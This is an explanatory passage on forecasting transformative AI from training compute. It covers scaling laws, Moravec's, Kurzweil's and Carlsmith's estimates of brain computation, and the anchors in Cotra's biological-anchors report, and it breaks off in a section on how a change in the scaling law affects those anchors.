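# Forecasting transformative AI from training compute: brain comparisons, evolution and task length

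## How can the date of transformative AI be forecast from computation?

To forecast when artificial intelligence will change the world economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, a forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to produce such an AI, then work out in which year somebody could pay for it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra based her estimates of the computation on the human brain, human childhood and the evolution of animals, and her median date was 2050. Other forecasters have kept her method and changed the numbers, or replaced the biological comparisons with something else.

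### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra quantified this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. This is growth of 32 per cent a year, slightly above the 20 to 30 per cent that Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives for her definition.

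Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI took it to mean something much smaller, like the changes people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets the bar so high that even surveillance that permanently strengthens authoritarian governments falls far short of it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, usually means a program that matches people at every task they can do. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines AGI by its capability and transformative AI by its effect. A system that is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others might still speed up economic growth tenfold, and so might a collection of specialised programs. Either would be transformative without being AGI. An AGI would not be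 transformative while regulators kept it out of the economy.

Cotra liked the definition because it avoids arguments about whether a machine has feelings, or whether it is one program or many. But it is vague about what anybody would build, so for the calculation she used the narrower idea of a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have the required effect once many copies of it were at work. She pictured a virtual worker who does what a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought that would be sufficient, though perhaps a little more than necessary.

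### Counting the computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed, and differs from training compute as a car's speed differs from the length of a journey. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

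*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip used for training, at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It puts the training compute of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need some 1,200 years to do that much computation. Meta used 16,384 of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed (the usual range is 20 to 60 per cent), they would take about 67 days.

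A language model of this kind is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, describes this as massive trial and error, in contrast to programming, where a person writes out every step. Running the model means using it after training, with the parameters fixed.

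For today's language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six operations per parameter per token from two steps. To predict a token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. A finished model needs only the first step, so it uses two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A training run therefore takes as much computation as running the finished model on three times the training text.

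The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the passages the model handles at once. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only the active ones count. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues made a fuller count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which differs from the formula's result by about 6 per cent. Companies now also train their models further after this first stage, which adds to the total compute. This further training took about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These corrections matter little to a forecast whose other inputs may be wrong by factors of thousands.

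### Why forecasters chose compute

The link between compute and ability came from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. The error is measured as "loss", which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their fit implies that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent when model size and data are well chosen.

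Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite model, which shrinks as N grows, and from using finite data, which shrinks as D grows.

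The new fit changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations of training compute, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much. Forecasts that start from the size of a brain rely on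 a similar relation.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute by the formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Developers do not always follow the rule. Meta trained the small Llama 3 model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model takes less compute to run once it is trained. Training it took more compute than training Chinchilla, which has about nine times as many parameters.

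Scaling laws appealed to forecasters because a company could apparently buy a predictable improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists further reasons to forecast from compute in its guide to Cotra's report. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. By Epoch AI's figures, compute had grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

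One weakness in this reasoning is that a scaling law predicts loss, but no formula of this type gives the loss at which a model could do, say, competent scientific research. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. Karnofsky points to another assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the work that matters, and this last step could be prohibitively hard.

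### Two lines that cross

The forecasts share a template that can be drawn as a graph, with years on the horizontal axis and FLOP, in powers of ten, on the vertical axis. One line is the training requirement, the training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with a given year's algorithms. It slopes downwards because of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The other line is the largest training run that a developer could afford. It slopes upwards because developers spend more on their largest runs over time and each dollar buys more operations as hardware improves. The forecast date is the year in which the lines cross.

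On a scale of powers of ten, steady growth makes a straight line, and growth rates that would otherwise multiply can simply be added. This gives:

**years = (orders of magnitude still to cover) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)**

The numerator is the current gap between the lines, and the denominator is the sum of the rates at which algorithms improve, hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow.

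In a hypothetical example, transformative AI would need 10³⁵ FLOP with today's algorithms, and the largest affordable run is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap is ten orders of magnitude. Better algorithms lower the requirement by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, while better hardware and higher spending raise affordable compute by 0.1 and 0.2. The gap therefore shrinks by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three, and closes in 20 years. By then the requirement has fallen by four orders of magnitude and affordable compute has risen by six, so both are 10³¹ FLOP. If every rate were twice as high, the gap would close in 10 years.

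Some forecasters instead hold the requirement fixed and count algorithmic gains in the rising line. That line then shows effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. In the example, effective compute reaches 10³⁵ after the same 20 years.

If the compute requirement were ten times higher than estimated, the forecast date would be only two years later with growth of half an order of magnitude a year, or one year later with growth of a full order. But the uncertainty is much larger than a factor of ten. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, which is 44 years of growth at the slower rate.

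The rates may also change. If budgets in the example stop growing after five years, the first 2.5 orders of magnitude still take five years, but the remaining 7.5 are gained at only 0.3 a year and take another 25. The forecast date moves from 20 years away to 30. Any forecast that runs for decades therefore has to assume something about when spending will level off.

With this much uncertainty, forecasters usually want a probability for each year rather than a single date. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 10³⁰, 10³⁵ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and the lines approach each other by half an order of magnitude a year. They then meet after 10, 20 or 30 years, so the probability that training has become affordable is one third after 10 years and two thirds after 20. Cotra did the same calculation with a continuous distribution of requirements.

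The crossing marks the year in which somebody could pay for the training, which Cotra used as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She gave reasons why this date might be too late or too early. Several specialised models could together transform the economy before anyone could afford a single model that does so, or the compute could be affordable while suitable data and training environments were still missing. One commenter on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) thought that anyone who sees data as the bottleneck could account for it by starting with a much higher compute requirement and lowering it at the rate data collection improves. The commenter conceded that this makes the forecasting model harder to use and its results less interesting.

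Estimating how much computation is required to train transformative AI is the harder half of the problem, and forecasters have approached it in three ways. Some start from biology and treat a quantity such as the computation a brain performs during childhood as a guide to what training a comparable machine would take. Others start from scaling laws and extend the fitted curves to the point where a model's errors would be small enough for it to do human work. A third group starts from task length. Some of them reason that AI needs more training compute for work that takes people weeks than for work that takes them seconds, because each attempt takes more computation. The rest don't estimate the requirement and instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI completes in tests.

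## How fast does a human brain compute, and what happened when machines became that fast?

Early forecasters estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then looked for the year in which a computer would be as fast. They did not account for the computation needed to train a system. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known forecast of this sort in *Mind Children* (1988), and supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's speed within about fifteen years.

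### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, whose work computers could already imitate. This thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye picks out spots, lines and movement before sending signals to the brain. Computer vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs that do the same with television pictures. The number of instructions those programs need gives a rough estimate of how much computing a given amount of nerve tissue does.

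Moravec (1989) writes in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, that about a million nerve fibres carry results out of the retina, each delivering about ten a second. He says a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result.

**10⁶ fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second**

This was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons (nerve cells) as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He used a factor of 10,000 as a compromise.

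**10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ instructions per second**

Ten years later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) kept the figure for the retina but scaled it by volume alone. Multiplying 10⁹ by 10⁵ gave 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The tenfold increase came entirely from the scaling factor. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) compared weights instead. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier than the retina's 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry, which again gives 10¹⁴ after rounding.

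In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling up from the retina. The retina is flat and highly specialised, and he doubted that it could represent the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also thought neurons were a better basis for comparison than volume. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make Moravec's 10¹⁴ ten to a hundred times too high, although Sandberg wrote that it might be too small. His separate estimate from the wiring of the cortex was 10¹⁶, a hundred times more than Moravec's.

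Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computation per unit of volume, however many cells that took. He accepted that the retina is untypical but could not say whether relying on it made his estimate too high or too low. The retina may do more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, because vision matters so much, or less, because it has to be transparent.

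His figure was also for efficient programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons do together. 10¹⁴ instructions a second divided among 100 billion neurons is only 1,000 per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second at chess, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, and took the result as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if the calculation had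 produced that figure.

### Counting connections instead

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, based his estimate on the connections between neurons rather than on the retina. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second.

**10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second**

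Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times the figure Moravec gave the year before. The rate of 200 calculations per second per connection is the weakest of its three inputs, because it assumes that every connection is always active. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power by 2020 and AI to reach or exceed human level by 2030. He expected the software to come later because developers would need the fast machines to write it. Dettmers thought the brain's computing power was so much greater than Kurzweil's estimate that no computer would match it this century.

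In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise used several estimates of the brain's speed to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy and has an academic background in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating what speed would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, given the right software. He didn't ask what the brain's own speed is because he thought that question was ill-defined. Similarly, an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, but the steel bridge isn't equivalent to any particular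 number of bricks. A speed that is enough may also be far more than the minimum.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thought that an average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, which would mean that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing.

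**10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

A separate estimate for the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Kurzweil's estimate differs from the lower part of this range mostly because he assumed a firing rate at least 200 times higher.

The brain also has to learn, which involves changing the synapses, and Carlsmith considered this one of the largest uncertainties. His best guess was that another 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing would be enough for learning. In his view, other kinds of signalling, such as the larger molecules that neurons release and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia, added little because they are mostly slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes. He cites a published estimate that a neuron needs several hundred spikes to release one packet of one type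 of these molecules. Some experts were open to much higher numbers. A very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Moravec's functional method estimates the retina's computation and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seemed to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's 10⁹, though Carlsmith was very unsure of those numbers. The scaling factor from retina to brain could be from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

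Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. In his middle case, he assumed that fully human performance would take a hundred times more, and that this sort of recognition occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain. With these last inputs, which he called "very made-up", the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

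His limit method starts from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, or fewer if each operation erases more bits, as it does in present-day designs. Several experts were confident that matching a brain requires far less than this, although the figure isn't a strict ceiling, because a brain need not work through anything like ordinary FLOP.

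The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as a step in a standard supercomputer test, then converted the result into FLOP/s using the ratio between test scores and FLOP/s in eight large machines. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single V100, a chip sold for about $10,000, and thought the chip communicated at least as well. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

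| Method | What it starts from | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image-recognition network | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most about 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
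| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. His central range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, came from the mechanistic method and includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. The methods' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they overlap. For instance, the supercomputer comparison counts the same spikes across the same synapses as the mechanistic method. Carlsmith also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. A forecaster who uses his range is left with four orders of magnitude of uncertainty, which amounts to eight years at the earlier example's rate of half an order of magnitude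 a year.

### The machines arrive

In 1988 Moravec correctly forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists several supercomputers that were already faster than that, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. (A footnote in Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates the crossing to 2008, several years too late.) By 2020 a single V100 GPU could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷, twenty times Kurzweil's brain estimate. A single H100, a later GPU, comes close to Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵.

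FLOP are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, and a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to use its speed. But these differences are small compared with the margin by which the largest machines passed his estimate.

Human-level AI did not follow in that decade or the next. The supercomputers mostly did other work, and nobody had a program that could make one behave like a person. In 2004 a company called Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight using about a billion operations a second, equivalent to a guppy's brainpower by Moravec's numbers.

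### What Moravec had predicted

People still disagree about what Moravec forecast, and therefore about whether his forecast failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his general case against biological comparisons, with an imaginary conversation set in 1988. The fictional Moravec says that "strong AI" will arrive in about 2010, because supercomputers will match the brain by then.

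Several readers objected in the comments under the essay. Christiano quoted what he took to be the source, a passage in Moravec's *Mind Children* predicting that, if progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for a humanlike computer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec expected the large effects of AI somewhere between those years, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book again and found a section called "Human equivalence in 40 years", about the computing power of personal computers, and a passage that seemed to say machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. The pseudonymous essayist gwern pointed out that the 1998 paper makes cheap hardware a precondition for the research but doesn't predict when the research would succeed. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec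 might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing the earlier prediction become less likely.

Texts from the time of the book don't support the date of 2010. Kirkus Reviews in 1988 quoted the opening of *Mind Children*, where Moravec says he believes robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council site gives forty years for human equivalence in perception and movement as well as reasoning. In the 1989 article, Moravec treated software as a separate problem from hardware. He expected robots and reasoning programs to be ready to be combined by about 2030, and thought that combining them might take many more years.

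Moravec also did not expect the first computer fast enough to be put to this use. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to make one artificial person when real people were plentiful and cheap. He expected AI to make economic sense only once a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. A caption in the 1989 article already says that supercomputers at $10 million or more apiece "are reserved for serious work", so his 1998 argument does not seem to be the revision that Yudkowsky suspected.

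Yudkowsky would have a stronger case against Moravec's earlier forecasts. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that engineers could close a millionfold gap in computing power in ten years, and that human equivalence might come by the next decade. He had in mind a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. When no such programme appeared, he changed his forecast to human equivalence in about twenty years, on a multimillion-dollar computer. He recounts these changes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998).

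| Forecast made in | Speed of a brain (operations per second) | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | about 10¹² | Millions of linked microprocessors, in a crash programme | In as little as 10 years |
| Soon after 1978 | not restated | Multimillion-dollar computer | In 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Personal computer | In 40 years; humanlike robots common within 50 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | Hardware in the 2020s; humanlike competence in 40 years |
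| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Robot with an onboard computer | By 2040 |

The first two dates passed without human-level AI, but the later ones have not arrived, so the forecast in *Mind Children* is still open. But one of its supporting assumptions has already proved wrong. Companies did eventually devote machines costing far more than $20 million to single AI models, because a trained model can be copied and sold to millions of customers.

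### The cost of learning

Even on this more generous reading, Moravec's method had a gap. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". In 1998 he argued that AI had stood still from 1960 to 1990 because AI researchers' computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Since 1990, he wrote, the researchers' machines had doubled in speed every year, and programs had begun to read print, recognise speech and drive cars.

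The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this history proved so much. Chess, speech and image analysis had improved along with hardware, but Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processor speed. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster processor doesn't supply.

Moravec replied with a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the speed doubles every year, and they reach the 10⁸ MIPS of a brain in year 20. If the same money went to ten researchers with a supercomputer each, they would reach that speed by year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model was incomplete because it didn't specify how many trials were needed or what each one cost.

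In machine learning the computer carries out most of the trials, and the training compute is roughly the number of trials multiplied by the computation each one takes. The speed of a brain is at best a guide to the computation needed for one trial. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A computer just fast enough to classify ten pictures a second with the finished network would have needed about three years to train it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned from about five million games against itself.

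Moravec had noticed part of this. In the 1998 paper he imagined that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning once, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. By his figures, the factory computer for a humanlike robot would run at 10¹⁷ instructions a second. He did not say how long it would have to run, and his predicted dates were still for the computer inside the robot.

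Carlsmith saw an advantage in forecasting from training compute instead. The usual objection to Moravec and Kurzweil was that hardware is useless without software, and nobody could say how hard the software would be to write. Since training produces the software, an estimate of training compute quantifies at least part of that difficulty. Carlsmith left that estimate to his colleague Cotra, who used his figures for the brain to work out how much compute each trial would take and then had to find some basis for estimating the number of trials.

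## How did the biological anchors report get from a brain to a training requirement?

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She allowed researchers two to five years to design the model and assumed they had all the data and training environments they needed.

She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, because she didn't trust any single one. Each anchor is a spread of possible values with a median, and its weight is her probability that the true requirement lies roughly where the anchor puts it.

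| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | The model is somewhat larger than a brain, and each training example lasts seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model runs as fast as in the neural network anchors but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
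| Medium-horizon neural network | As for short horizon, but each example lasts from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | As for short horizon, but each example lasts from weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | It takes more than any of the anchors predicts | not estimated | 10% |

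These figures come from Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives medians of 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. It also swaps their weights, putting 15 per cent on the short horizon and 20 per cent on the long one. Cotra warned when she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still "very much in flux", which may explain the differences.

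The lifetime and evolution anchors take a total amount of computation directly from biology. Of the other four, the three neural network anchors take only the brain's speed from biology, and the genome anchor also takes the size of the genome. All four rely on experience with machine learning to estimate the amount of training. The neural network anchors estimate the compute needed to train a model as good as a brain and, as Epoch AI points out, don't correspond to anything that happened to one.

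### The lifetime anchor

Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to grow from a baby to peak productivity. She used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's speed, in line with Carlsmith's conclusion.

**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is only ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It would cost $10 million at Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020.

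She then multiplied the total by 1,000. She chose this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but partly because GPT-3, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had needed far more experience than a person gets, and none of them was close to being transformative. Someone reading at normal speed would take about 100 lifetimes to finish GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, and OpenAI Five on 200 lifetimes of the video game Dota 2.

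Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like or that objects have edges. Giving a model the same start would take some computation.

Another reason came from Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their counterparts in nature. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's speed was more like the energy used to run an invention, and the computation of a whole childhood more like the cost of making one, so she expected AI to compare worse on childhood computation.

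**10²⁴ FLOP × 1,000 = 10²⁷ FLOP**

The factor of 1,000 is the median of a very wide distribution, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. Under this anchor, a thousand childhoods' worth of computation has an even chance of being enough, but the requirement could be much larger.

The last adjustment moved the median from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The distribution was wide enough to give some probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used without producing a transformative model. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ she reduced the probabilities, with smaller reductions at higher values, reasoning that AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million and that companies would have paid much more if they had expected a large profit. She left the probabilities above 10²⁷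 alone. These cuts removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5 per cent of any other's.

Later training runs support her decision not to use the bare figure of 10²⁴, at least for current kinds of models. Llama 3.1 405B used almost forty times as much training compute and did not transform the economy.

### A neural network the size of a brain

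For the neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities: how much computation the model does per second of experience, how many seconds each training example lasts, and how many examples it needs.

**training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)**

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is three or four words long, however fast the computer runs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples for a model of that size.

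Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than nature's.

To get from F to P, she estimated how many operations per second each parameter is used in. In typical networks, a parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network processes an input. She expected a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second, and a synapse, the part of a brain most like a parameter, carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, which implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose about 30 operations per parameter per second, a little above the middle of the range, because a model with fewer parameters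 needs less data and researchers would try to do more computation with each parameter.

**10¹⁶ FLOP per second / 30 FLOP per parameter per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters**

That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has, and close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

For the number of examples she used a scaling law with an exponent of about 0.8. In one of her worked examples K is 1,700, and with that value the law gives:

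**1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples**

This is about two examples for every parameter. What remains is the length of each example, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She therefore divided the range into three and gave each part its own anchor. With the middle of the short range, 32 seconds, the calculation is:

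**10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP**

The result is 200 million times the bare lifetime figure of 10²⁴. The model's higher speed accounts for a factor of ten, and its greater amount of experience accounts for the remaining factor of 20 million. Its 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, at 32 seconds each, add up to some 660 million years, or about 20 million human lifetimes of 32 years. The neural network anchors are so much higher than the lifetime anchor because they assume that AI will keep learning as inefficiently as it did in 2020.

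| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value | Calculation with middle values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

Calculating with middle values gives results 2 to 20 times higher than Cotra's medians. Her program sampled every input from a probability distribution, and the median of the results need not equal the product of the middle values. But her medians also aren't quite consistent with each other, because the three anchors differ only in horizon, which grows by a factor of 1,000 at each step, while the medians grow by a factor of about 3,000. Even a twentyfold error would move the forecast by less than three years at a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

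### When the scaling law changed

With an exponent of 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. It also does ten times as much computation on each one, so training takes about 60 times the compute. Cotra's law already required data to grow faster than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, since their advice corresponds to an exponent of about one third.

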